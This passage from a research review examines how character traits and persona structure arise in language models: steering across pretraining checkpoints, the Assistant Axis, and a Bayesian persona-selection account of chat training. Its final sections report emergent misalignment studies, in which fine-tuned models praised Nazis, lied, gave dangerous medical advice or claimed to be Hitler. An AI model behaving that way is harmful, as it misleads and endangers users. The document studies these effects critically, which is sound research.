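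For base models, the evidence is limited to matching documents. Nobody in these studies changed a base model's estimate of who was writing and measured the effect on its output. A researcher could compute a direction from British and American spellings of the same sentences, then steer the model along it while it continues a story about a family dinner. If only the spelling changes, the model has a spelling feature, but if the family also starts to pay in pounds and argue about the NHS, the spelling is tied to something wider about where the writer lives.

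## When character traits appear during pretraining

If a base model learns about kinds of people because this helps it predict text, it should represent character traits before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by steering one model at 17 points during its pretraining. They could steer it towards three of the four traits they studied after it had trained on about 0.2% of its text. The evidence for this early date is fairly strong, but what the model has learned by then is less clear.

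### Four traits at 17 checkpoints

The model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint for roughly every 4 billion tokens of pretraining. The traits were evil (trying to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. For each trait, the model wrote 100 continuations of the sketches of Alex at each checkpoint, and the researchers computed a persona vector from the passages that passed the judge's filter. They steered the same checkpoint with this vector on 20 new situations that gave no hint of Alex's character, and sampled ten continuations of each. The judge scored the trait out of 100, and the table shows how many points steering added to the average score at 11 of the checkpoints.

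| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | – | – | – | – |
| 8.4 billion | – | – | – | – |
| 12.6 billion | 9.7* | 12.1* | 16.9* | – |
| 21 billion | 8.7 | 8.8 | 13.6* | 1.2 |
| 29 billion | 20.4* | 17.5* | 11.8* | 2.0* |
| 42 billion | 11.5* | 20.9* | 22.5* | −1.0 |
| 84 billion | 18.6* | 7.6 | 25.6* | 5.3* |
| 415 billion | 15.6* | 42.5* | 27.1* | 4.7* |
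| 3.0 trillion | 17.6* | 13.6* | 25.4* | 8.2* |
| 5.9 trillion | 19.0* | 30.4* | 32.0* | 8.9* |
| 6.1 trillion (end) | 16.5* | 16.2* | 38.1* | 5.3* |

A dash means the passages failed the filter, so there was no vector. An asterisk marks p < 0.05, without correction for the number of tests.

Evil, sycophancy and impoliteness all became steerable at the third checkpoint, which the researchers put at 0.22% of pretraining. But two of the three effects were no longer significant at the next checkpoint. The sycophancy effect was not significant at four of the six checkpoints after it first appeared, and it became reliable only from 126 billion tokens, or 2% of pretraining, which is still very early. This timing rules out contamination from the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining, which begins only after 5.9 trillion tokens.

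### What the model has learned by then

Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their date conservative because they can't extract anything from a model's writing until it writes fluently. At 4 billion tokens, the model's text was too incoherent to extract any trait from. At 8 billion, it could write coherently when given an evil or humorous sketch, but the passages didn't show the trait. The model might already have represented these traits when it read about them.

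*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a second reason to expect this method to date traits too late. A model may encode a concept in a way that does not line up with its output, so steering with a difference of averages fails even though the concept is present. Tests that don't require fluent writing also suggest that traits appear earlier. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of the older Olmo 2 in which a suggested answer in the prompt began to affect the model's answer within a few billion tokens of training.

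The date could also be too early if the first vectors capture only the tone of words. Before a model's first layer, each token has a fixed embedding that doesn't depend on context. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared these embeddings for emotion words with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The correlation was about 0.5 in all six models tested, and rose to between 0.71 and 0.78 at a later layer. Vocabulary alone therefore carries much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, and a model early in pretraining could use it without representing anyone's character.

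Sample passages from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens suggest that the sycophancy vector may represent warm approval at this stage, whoever is giving it. In one test, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered model wrote that Alex's clients were happy, smiled at him and loved him. The judge gave this passage 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, although Alex doesn't flatter anyone in it. The unsteered version comes closer to sycophancy, because Alex says he guesses the new process is a good thing. In a second steered passage, which scored 77, somebody praises Alex.

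The evil samples are more convincing. When asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote about his products, while the steered model wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The steered passage has a goal and victims as well as violent words. But the researchers chose these few examples, and nobody has checked the early vectors against a direction for grim or cheerful subject matter.

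### Why humour comes late

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear earlier when they are more common and simpler in the training text. They argue that evil is shallow and found everywhere online, while humour requires an understanding of context that the model is still developing. They also say that evil levels off by about 12 billion tokens, but in their own figures its effect doubled between then and 29 billion tokens, then moved between 10 and 20 points with no clear trend.

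Only humour differed in timing, as the other three traits appeared at the same checkpoint. Humour first yielded a vector at 21 billion tokens, failed the filter again at 38 billion, and had an effect of only 5 points at the end of pretraining. The set-up may explain part of this gap, because the researchers applied the humour vector less strongly and at a later layer than the other vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because a humour vector from the model after supervised fine-tuning, applied at the same layer and strength, raised that model's score by 23 points.

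To test whether a trait's frequency in the training data matters, researchers would have to change the data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) did this for toxicity, which is related to evil and impoliteness. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity with less overlap with other features, although too much toxic text could make steering harder. So the amount of a trait in the data affects how distinctly a model represents it, but we don't yet know whether it also affects when the representation appears.

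### A much later date for emotions

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, used checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model of similar size, to test when steering towards six emotions begins to work. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then worked increasingly well. Fear was also among the first emotions that steering could produce, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and more weakly. The model could express anger when prompted well before steering could produce it.

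An emotion is not a character trait, but that hardly accounts for the distance between 0.2% and 68%. Several differences in method probably contribute:

- She and colleagues took their directions from the last token of short scenarios, such as someone cutting into a queue. The Olmo study used passages in which the model had already expressed the trait.
- They added a push of the same absolute size at every checkpoint, without adjusting for changes in the length of the activation vectors.
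- ChatGPT rated each passage for anger against a reference passage worth 10 points, which came from the finished chat model. This favours checkpoints that write like the finished model.

They also fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on dialogue before testing it. We can't tell which difference matters most without a study that runs both methods on the same checkpoints. The date when a trait becomes steerable depends on the method as well as the model, so the Olmo date is best read as the latest point at which a usable direction could have first appeared.

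### How the directions change

The vectors kept changing after they first appeared. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, and this rose steadily over later checkpoints. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were similar throughout, and the largest changes between them came early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted all the vectors in two dimensions, preserving the distances between them as far as possible. In this plot, the four traits were separate from the start. Evil and impoliteness moved along parallel paths, and sycophancy stayed close to where it began.

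They also looked for changes within traits. GPT-4.1 sorted the evil passages by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm from a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and harm for pleasure (sadism). Harm from a wounded ego or for an ideal was rare at every checkpoint. Sadism became more common early in training, about when the vector was changing fastest. In the sycophantic passages, the model became steadily less likely to avoid addressing the problem with what someone had said.

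The increase in sadism could come from the prompts, which is a simpler explanation than the model's idea of evil growing darker. The sketch that the researchers print as typical describes sadism, with Alex finding "a deep, unsettling satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates". A model that gets better at following its prompt will write more sadism from that sketch, even if its general representation of evil people stays the same. The researchers say that the prompts partly explain which roots are common. The human check on GPT-4.1's labels was also small, with six cases of sadism and two of wounded ego.

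### Three ways of writing about an evil person

The comparison of sketches, dialogues and stories covered only the evil trait in the model at the end of pretraining. Each cell shows the mean and standard deviation of the change in the judge's score.

| Source of the vector | Sketch prompts | Dialogue prompts | Story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (score) | 1.5 ± 8.7 | 1.3 ± 7.0 | 1.9 ± 7.1 |
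| Sketches | +11.2 ± 26.5 | +21.5 ± 31.2 | +6.7 ± 22.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 ± 26.1 | +18.8 ± 29.3 | +3.7 ± 18.2 |
| Stories | +7.7 ± 21.8 | +25.5 ± 35.2 | +5.8 ± 19.9 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 ± 24.9 | +20.1 ± 28.7 | +8.3 ± 25.7 |

Every effect except that of the dialogue vector on stories was statistically significant. Outside the dialogue column, however, the standard deviations are two to five times the averages. An average rise of 11 points probably means that steering turned a minority of passages villainous and left most harmless, rather than making each one slightly more evil. If one passage in six scored 70 and the rest scored 0, the average would be about 12 and the standard deviation about 26, which is close to the first cell.

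The kind of prompt also mattered more than the source of the vector. Dialogue was the easiest to make evil with every vector, perhaps because Alex speaks for himself there.

Small differences between the cells mean little. In the main experiment, the sketch vector raised the same final checkpoint's score by 16.5 points in what appears to be the same test as the first cell. The choice of judge affects the scores even more. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both filtering and scoring raised the average scores of steered dialogues from 20–27 to 33–48. The two judges led to nearly the same vectors, so the direction is more certain than the size of its effect.

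### Steering the chat versions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the base model's vectors to the chat-trained versions of Olmo 3. If chat training had erased the traits and built new ones, these vectors should have stopped working.

| Vector taken at | Model steered | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Base model | 16.5* | 16.2* | 38.1* | 5.3* |
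| End of pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | 24.0* | 9.8* | 20.0* | 6.4* |
| End of pretraining | After preference training | 12.6* | 7.7* | 10.3* | 3.2* |
| End of pretraining | Final chat model | 11.3* | 7.1* | 9.6* | 1.2* |
| 3.0 trillion tokens | Final chat model | 4.8* | 11.1* | 6.3* | 1.3* |
| 210 billion tokens | Final chat model | 5.2* | 9.0* | −0.1 | 0.2* |
| 12.6 billion tokens | Final chat model | 0.1* | 4.7* | 0.8 | – |

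Vectors from the end of pretraining still worked on the final chat model, though less well. Preference training roughly halved the effect for evil, impoliteness and humour, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed little except for humour. The researchers conclude that suppression happens mainly during preference training. But for sycophancy and impoliteness, the effect dropped more between the base model and the fine-tuned one. That comparison is rough because the chat versions received their prompts in a different format, and for impoliteness the layer and strength also changed.

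The earliest vectors for evil and impoliteness had little or no effect on the finished chat model, although the abstract describes the earliest vectors as effective. The evil vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the evil score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but negligible in practice. Impoliteness had no significant effect until the vectors from 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Only sycophancy transferred from the start, and its early vector may represent general approval.

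### What a cosine of 0.3 means

How can a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction steer at all? Much of the answer is that the early successes involved no such mismatch. The vector from 12.6 billion tokens steered the checkpoint it came from, and its angle to a later vector has no bearing on that. The question arises only when an early vector steers a later model. Olmo 3's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore well above chance, but most of the vector still points elsewhere. With every vector scaled to length 1,

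$$v_{\text{early}} = 0.3\, v_{\text{final}} + 0.95\, u$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v_{\text{final}}$. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately a matrix $J$ times the push, so the early vector changes them by $0.3\,J v_{\text{final}} + 0.95\,J u$. If the second part has no effect on the output, the early vector should do about 30% of what the final one does. If $u$ also promotes the trait, it should do more.

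Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that both cases are common. Whenever $Ju$ is zero, adding any amount of $u$ leaves the result unchanged, so steering can never single out one true direction. In two chat models, they compared vectors from two extraction methods for five traits. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts differed little. But the texts would also differ little if neither vector had much effect, which seems a likely explanation where vectors pointing in partly opposite directions gave similar results.

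No single explanation fits the Olmo figures. On the final chat model, the earliest vector had less than 1% of the final vector's effect for evil, but about two thirds of it for sycophancy. The judge's score may not rise in proportion to the strength of the steering, which could explain the evil result if weak steering rarely makes a passage read as evil. The chat model may also be especially hard to steer toward evil. An early vector that steers a later model shares some usable component with the final vector, but this doesn't show that the two vectors represent the same trait.

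The random and label-shuffled controls do not resolve this question either, because they covered only base checkpoints. The team reports no such controls for the transfers to chat models, where the early effects are smallest and a comparison would help most.

### A second model

The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the 0.2% figure. Evil and impoliteness were steerable at that checkpoint, while sycophancy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). As in Olmo 3, vectors from later checkpoints steered the chat version more effectively, and sadism again became more common in the evil passages.

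Some findings did not carry over. Sycophantic passages did not become less evasive during training. Most evil vectors raised the chat version's score by less than 5 points, and none raised it by as much as 10, although later vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness had strong effects on the same model, nearly 30 points in many cases. The researchers say humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in Olmo 3, which would be evidence against a general rule that humour appears late in pretraining, but their detailed results for Apertus don't include humour.

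### From traits to characters

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and chat training only changes how strongly it is expressed. Their evidence is limited to four trait directions in two small models. A character would combine such traits with beliefs, skills and goals, and the study didn't test whether steering one trait changes the others. Evil and impoliteness follow parallel paths, which suggests they may be linked, but the passages may just contain many characters who are both evil and rude.

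A direction can also exist before the behaviour that depends on it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered models towards a pleasant or unpleasant state while they processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and had them choose a zone. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the state had almost no effect on the base model's choice. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning and emerged mainly during preference training. Here chat training connected the state to a choice it had barely influenced before, rather than only making an existing behaviour stronger or weaker.

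The researchers also argue that pretraining is the best stage at which to intervene on harmful traits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a version of this idea by varying the descriptions of AI in the training text. This changed how the models behaved by default. But all four models, including the one with the most favourable pretraining, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, so influencing a trait early does not necessarily protect it from later training.

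Sycophancy is the clearest example of a single trait label covering different behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that it is largely in place by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often adds little. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) use 13 checkpoints from five model families to divide it into two behaviours with different origins. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, while dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every chat-trained version. The researchers also varied who made the claim and how reliable that source was supposed to be, and the base models ranked the sources in the same order as the chat models trained from them. That ranking is closer to an estimate of who is speaking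 than anything a single sycophancy vector measures.

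## The range of personas and the Assistant's place in it

Sycophancy and humour are single traits, but a character such as a consultant or a ghost has many traits and its own way of talking. Lu and colleagues compared several hundred such characters in chat models and found the Assistant near the edge of the range. They then tested base models and concluded that the same arrangement probably exists before chat training. However, both of their base-model tests depend on something taken from a chat model.

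### Mapping persona space

Claude Sonnet 4 helped Lu and colleagues create their 275 roles and wrote the prompts that told a chat model to play them. The model answered the same 240 questions in every role, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. The questions therefore can't explain a difference between two roles' average activations, though any other difference between the responses could, including prose style.

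A judge sorted the responses by how fully the model had taken on the role. In full role-play, the model never mentioned being an AI, while in partial role-play it identified itself as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, so a role such as *robot* could yield two vectors. The principal components of these vectors define what they call persona space.

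| Chat model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | One end of the first component | The other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The first component runs from fantastical or theatrical characters to people who review, analyse and advise. It is much the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 for every pair of models. The other components match less well. In Qwen and Llama, which correlate at 0.89 on the second component, it runs from collective beings such as a swarm or a hive to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. Gemma's third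 component is nearly unrelated to the third component in Qwen or Llama.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The first component again seemed to separate the traits developers want in an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from those they don't (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

The agreement between the three models is less surprising because they all answered the same questions under the same prompts, and any competent chat model asked to be a ghost will write something spooky. The first component also depends on which personas the researchers include. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) tested two smaller chat models with a different set of personas, which included cultural identities and habits such as writing in emoji. In that study, the first component ran from refusal to frustration.

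The personas may not lie along straight lines. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which used about 2,000 prompted personas, argues that they form a curved surface. If so, a push in a straight line could end outside the region where real personas lie. Lu and colleagues themselves think the assumption of a single linear direction for the Assistant is probably flawed.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues found that the default Assistant is extreme on the first component and fairly ordinary on the next nine. They asked the model the same 240 questions with no system prompt and with four prompts that told it to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself". They then averaged the activations over these responses and measured where the average fell on each component, taking the two most extreme roles as 0 and 1. The average was 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and between 0.27 and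 0.50 from the nearer end on each of the next nine.

They then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of averages:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default Assistant, and $r_1$ to $r_N$ are the vectors for the fully played roles. The axis points from the average character towards the Assistant. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. The two directions are clearly related, but at a cosine of 0.71, about half of a vector's squared length lies outside the component.

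How persona space was built may partly explain why its first component measures likeness to the Assistant. Qwen's 463 vectors come from at most 275 roles, so at least 188 roles must have supplied two vectors, one for when the model dropped its AI identity and one for when it kept it. The same arithmetic gives at least 173 such roles for Gemma and 102 for Llama. So the researchers had put a contrast between the Assistant and other speakers into the data before they looked for the main source of variation. Repeating the analysis with only the fully played roles would show how much this matters.

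The first component doesn't always measure likeness to the Assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant did not fall at one end. This is one reason Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages. It also makes the pattern harder to trace to pretraining. If Llama 3.1 and 3.3 were trained from the same base model, chat training must have helped determine whether likeness to the Assistant became the main difference between roles.

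In chat models, steering along the axis affects who appears to be speaking. Lu and colleagues gave models 50 roles that they usually play while still calling themselves an AI, and steered them away from the Assistant. When Qwen was prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered model's answer was Qwen. With moderate steering, the answer was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering it was C-17, who prays to the god of the code. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious persona.

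### A base model reading a chat model's role-play

In the first base-model test, the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the chat version's responses. The base model's first three components were close to the chat model's, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.93, and the default Assistant again fell at one end of the first component. Lu and colleagues call the two sets of components nearly identical and infer that these dimensions are probably already present in base models and inherited from the pretraining text.

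"Nearly identical" overstates the similarity of the later components. A cosine of 0.83 means that only 69% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The paper also lists the five roles nearest each end of every component, and for each of the three components, the base and chat lists share only three of ten roles. The first component still makes a similar contrast in both versions, with bohemians and bards opposite engineers. But one version of the third component places a teacher and a tutor opposite an archaeologist and a composer, while the other places a mechanic and a tutor opposite a virus and a simulacrum.

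It is also unclear which model the roles in the table above belong to. The paper's main text lists them for the chat version of Gemma, but its appendix lists the same roles for the base version, so one of the labels must be wrong. This doesn't affect the main result, because the cosines don't depend on the labels.

The test rules out the possibility that chat training created the representations that distinguish a ghost's answers from an analyst's, because the base model's components should then have looked quite different. But a base model has to distinguish these texts to predict them, since a word like "moonlight" is much more likely in one than in the other. These differences may not be the largest ones among the authors it imitates when it writes.

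A chat model may also represent a role it plays, such as a ghost, differently from a character in ordinary fiction. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings in a chat version of Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories the model wrote on request. The study counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active in more than one setting, after filtering out rare features and those that depended on the prompt's wording. At early, middle and late layers, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the assigned roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

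Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played characters keep a core of features associated with the Assistant, which characters in stories lack. Part of this difference comes from the task, because about 60% of the features found only in stories related to how a story begins. Danilov and colleagues also measured activations inside the chat model, so the text of the role-play may not show the same Assistant influence. But if it does, the text that Lu and colleagues gave their base model portrayed 275 characters as the Assistant would play them, which is a poor sample of the characters in its pretraining data.

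### Steering base models with the chat models' axis

In the second test, Lu and colleagues had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete first-person openings such as "My job is to". They steered each model with the Assistant Axis from its chat version. Three of the openings were about the speaker's purpose, and two were about traits.

Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Both models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma less often mentioned extraverted traits such as *energetic* and neurotic ones such as *anxious*, while Llama less often mentioned creativity and curiosity.

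This is better evidence about authorship than the first test, because the openings don't identify the speaker. A direction for formal prose alone might make a psychic sound more formal, but it would be less likely to turn the psychic into a consultant. But occupation and style are correlated in the training text, so steering towards practical, expository writing would also make consultants more likely, because they write that way. Lu and colleagues don't report steering the base models with a random direction or one for expository style, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

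Steering Gemma with the first component instead of the axis produced more professional occupations and fewer in mental health. Religious purposes became less common in both cases. The part of the axis that the first component leaves out may therefore explain some of the extra therapists produced by steering with the axis. That part depends on the chat model's default responses, which sound much like those of a patient counsellor.

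The judge's categories also limit what the experiment could find. The religious category groups pastors with tarot readers and psychics, so a drop in that category could mean less religion or only less fortune-telling. No category covers AIs or other software, so if a completion had begun "My purpose is to assist you with any questions", the judge would have had to label the speaker a professional or "other". Lu and colleagues chose the categories after a first look at the completions, so AI speakers were presumably rare. But the missing category weakens their conclusion that the axis comes mainly from helpful human personas and becomes associated with being an AI only during chat training.

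### What it would mean for the axis to exist already

A small example shows how much we can infer from the steering result. Suppose a layer has two activations. In the chat model, the default Assistant averages (3, 2) and the role-played characters average (1, 0), so the axis is the difference between these averages, (2, 2). In the base model, raising the first number makes practical advice more likely, and the second number has no effect on the output. Steering the base model along (2, 2) will produce more consultants and fewer psychics, much as in the real experiment.

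If the authors that this base model has learned to imitate differ only in the first number, its direction for practical authors is (1, 0). That direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the chat model's axis and no component along the second number, which might have come to stand for being an AI. The base model can use the axis because half of it was already there. We can't learn from steering how large the shared part is in a real model, or whether practical advice is one of the main ways in which the base model's authors differ.

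There is good evidence that base models contain something the Assistant Axis can act on. There is much less evidence that they contain the axis itself, with the authors they represent spread out along it and an empty place for the Assistant at one end. Lu and colleagues make clear in their methods that they took the axis from instruction-tuned models, but their preprint abstract states flatly that it is "also present in pre-trained models". The shorter abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML omits that sentence and no longer calls the axis the leading component of persona space. Lu and colleagues may have cut the sentence only for length.

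Anthropic's own summary of the study goes further than the paper. It says the researchers extracted the Assistant Axis from the base versions of "some of these models" and from their chat-trained counterparts, and found that the axes "looked very similar". This suggests that they derived an axis independently from several base models. The paper makes such a comparison for only one base model, Gemma, and it compares principal components computed for both versions from the chat model's responses. For Llama, the paper reports only steering with a direction that was not extracted from the base model.

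Later papers describe this result in different amounts of detail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues for a general direction between the assistant and other speakers that is "reported present in base models". *Where is the Mind* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count the minds in a language model, explains that the researchers derived the axis from chat models and then applied it to base models. It says the result suggests that chat training inherits existing persona structure, which is about as strong a claim as the tests support.

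### Looking for the arrangement in a base model's own text

Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closest to an extraction without borrowed material by deriving single-trait directions from a base model's own continuations. But they left whole characters for later work, so their results don't show where an assistant-like author would fall among other authors.

Research on emotions shows that a base model can have a broad, interpretable arrangement of related concepts that chat training largely preserves. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in a base Gemma model. The first principal component ran from cheerful to terrified and accounted for 26.7% of the variance, and the second ran from calm to agitated. According to *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, the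 first component's share in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was almost the same before and after chat training (26.7% and 27.3%). It is less certain that the same is true of personas, because people have long written about fear and joy, while the Assistant is a recent character.

An informal post, *can llms even teach exploring the teacher axis*, studies personas closer to the Assistant. It computes directions for a teacher and a good assistant in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using a dataset of maths tutoring dialogues. About 6% of replies used guiding questions both with and without steering along the teacher direction, so there is no sign that the base model uses the direction. Adding the markers that separate turns in a chat shifted the base model's activations by more than the difference between the base and chat models on the same questions, so a researcher who feeds a base model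 chat-formatted text may partly be measuring its reaction to the markers.

A more direct test would use plain documents by many kinds of author, such as a sermon, a consultant's report, a first-person ghost story and a reply on an advice forum. The base model would continue several examples of each, on matched subjects. The researcher would then average its activations for each kind of author and compute the principal components of those averages, without using any chat-model text. If the Assistant Axis builds on an arrangement that already exists in the base model, one of the leading components should separate helpful professionals from other authors and point in roughly the same direction as the chat model's axis. Steering the chat model along that component should then make it more like the Assistant in one direction and less like it in the other. If the leading components separate only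 fiction from non-fiction, or formal writing from casual, then chat training probably contributed more to the arrangement.

The base model's age would also matter. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, when the web already contained many chatbot transcripts. Their pretraining data may have included some, so an assistant-like author in either model could be partly a copy of earlier chatbots. Testing a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would show whether human authors are enough to produce the same arrangement.

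## Chat training as evidence about who is speaking

A base model can take on many personas, and chat training has to make it write as one assistant-like character in nearly every conversation. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that training does this by supplying evidence about who is speaking. Each training example pairs a user's message with a reply, and the reply is evidence of what kind of character would write it. Their thesis, the persona selection model, would explain why training on one narrow habit can change a chat model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

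### The thesis and its stronger form

According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. This distribution contains many candidates for the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on a reply $y$ to a message $x$ shifts weight toward the candidates who would have given that reply. After training, the model still has a distribution over candidates, so the conversation can affect which version of the Assistant replies. One should predict a chat model's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

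The thesis allows for chat training to teach new abilities. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so chat training has to teach it. On this account, the model learns that the Assistant knows the format. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and trace it to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others.

A stronger version, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning", treats each training example as evidence in a Bayesian update, just as text within a single document was evidence of whether its author was careful or careless. The update multiplies each speaker's weight by the probability that this speaker would have answered $x$ with $y$, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Fine-tuning stores the result in the parameters, so it carries over to every later conversation. The fine-tuned model would still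 only predict text, but with different expectations about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Three coders

Suppose a model starts with three candidates for the Assistant: an honest coder, a malicious one and a careless one. It then trains on a reply that contains insecure code. The table gives each coder's probability of writing that reply, first when the user didn't ask for insecure code and then when the user did.

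| Coder | Weight before | Probability, not requested | Weight after | Probability, requested | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Careless | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Without a request, the overall probability of the reply is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.3, or about 0.02. The malicious coder accounts for half of that, so this coder's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.50. A malicious coder would probably give harmful medical advice too, so one piece of code changes what the model will write about medicine. With a request, all three coders would probably have written the code, so the weights barely change.

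### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in GPT-4o, a chat model. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model afterwards sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same tasks did not show it.

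The rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the model, the training data and the judge. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite a study in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave such answers less than 0.4% of the time when a tenth of its fine-tuning data was ordinary helpful replies. The direction of the effect is more consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four model families, including the much larger Qwen3.5, and alignment scores fell in all four.

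Wang and colleagues showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and the advice in every subject caused more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects didn't cause misalignment.

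The persona account also covers cases that have little to do with harm. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained on archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Dubiński and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the training data included 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the same formatting as those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. These results are easier to interpret than the insecure-code ones. A general tendency towards bad behaviour wouldn't explain the 38 states, and no single answer about music identifies Hitler, so the model must have used the answers together as evidence about one person.

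### When the user asks for the behaviour

In another test, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure replies but changed the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. This is what we would expect from the example with three coders.

Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and worded the test questions like requests for class materials. The misalignment rate was 7.1%, compared with nearly zero for ordinary questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings, and GPT-4o trained on the requested code reached only 0.3%. So in one of the two models, the request had limited the misalignment to questions worded like class requests but had not prevented it. The conditioning account can explain this if an honest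 coder would hesitate slightly more than a malicious one, since small differences add up over 6,000 examples. But then ordinary questions should have produced some misalignment too.

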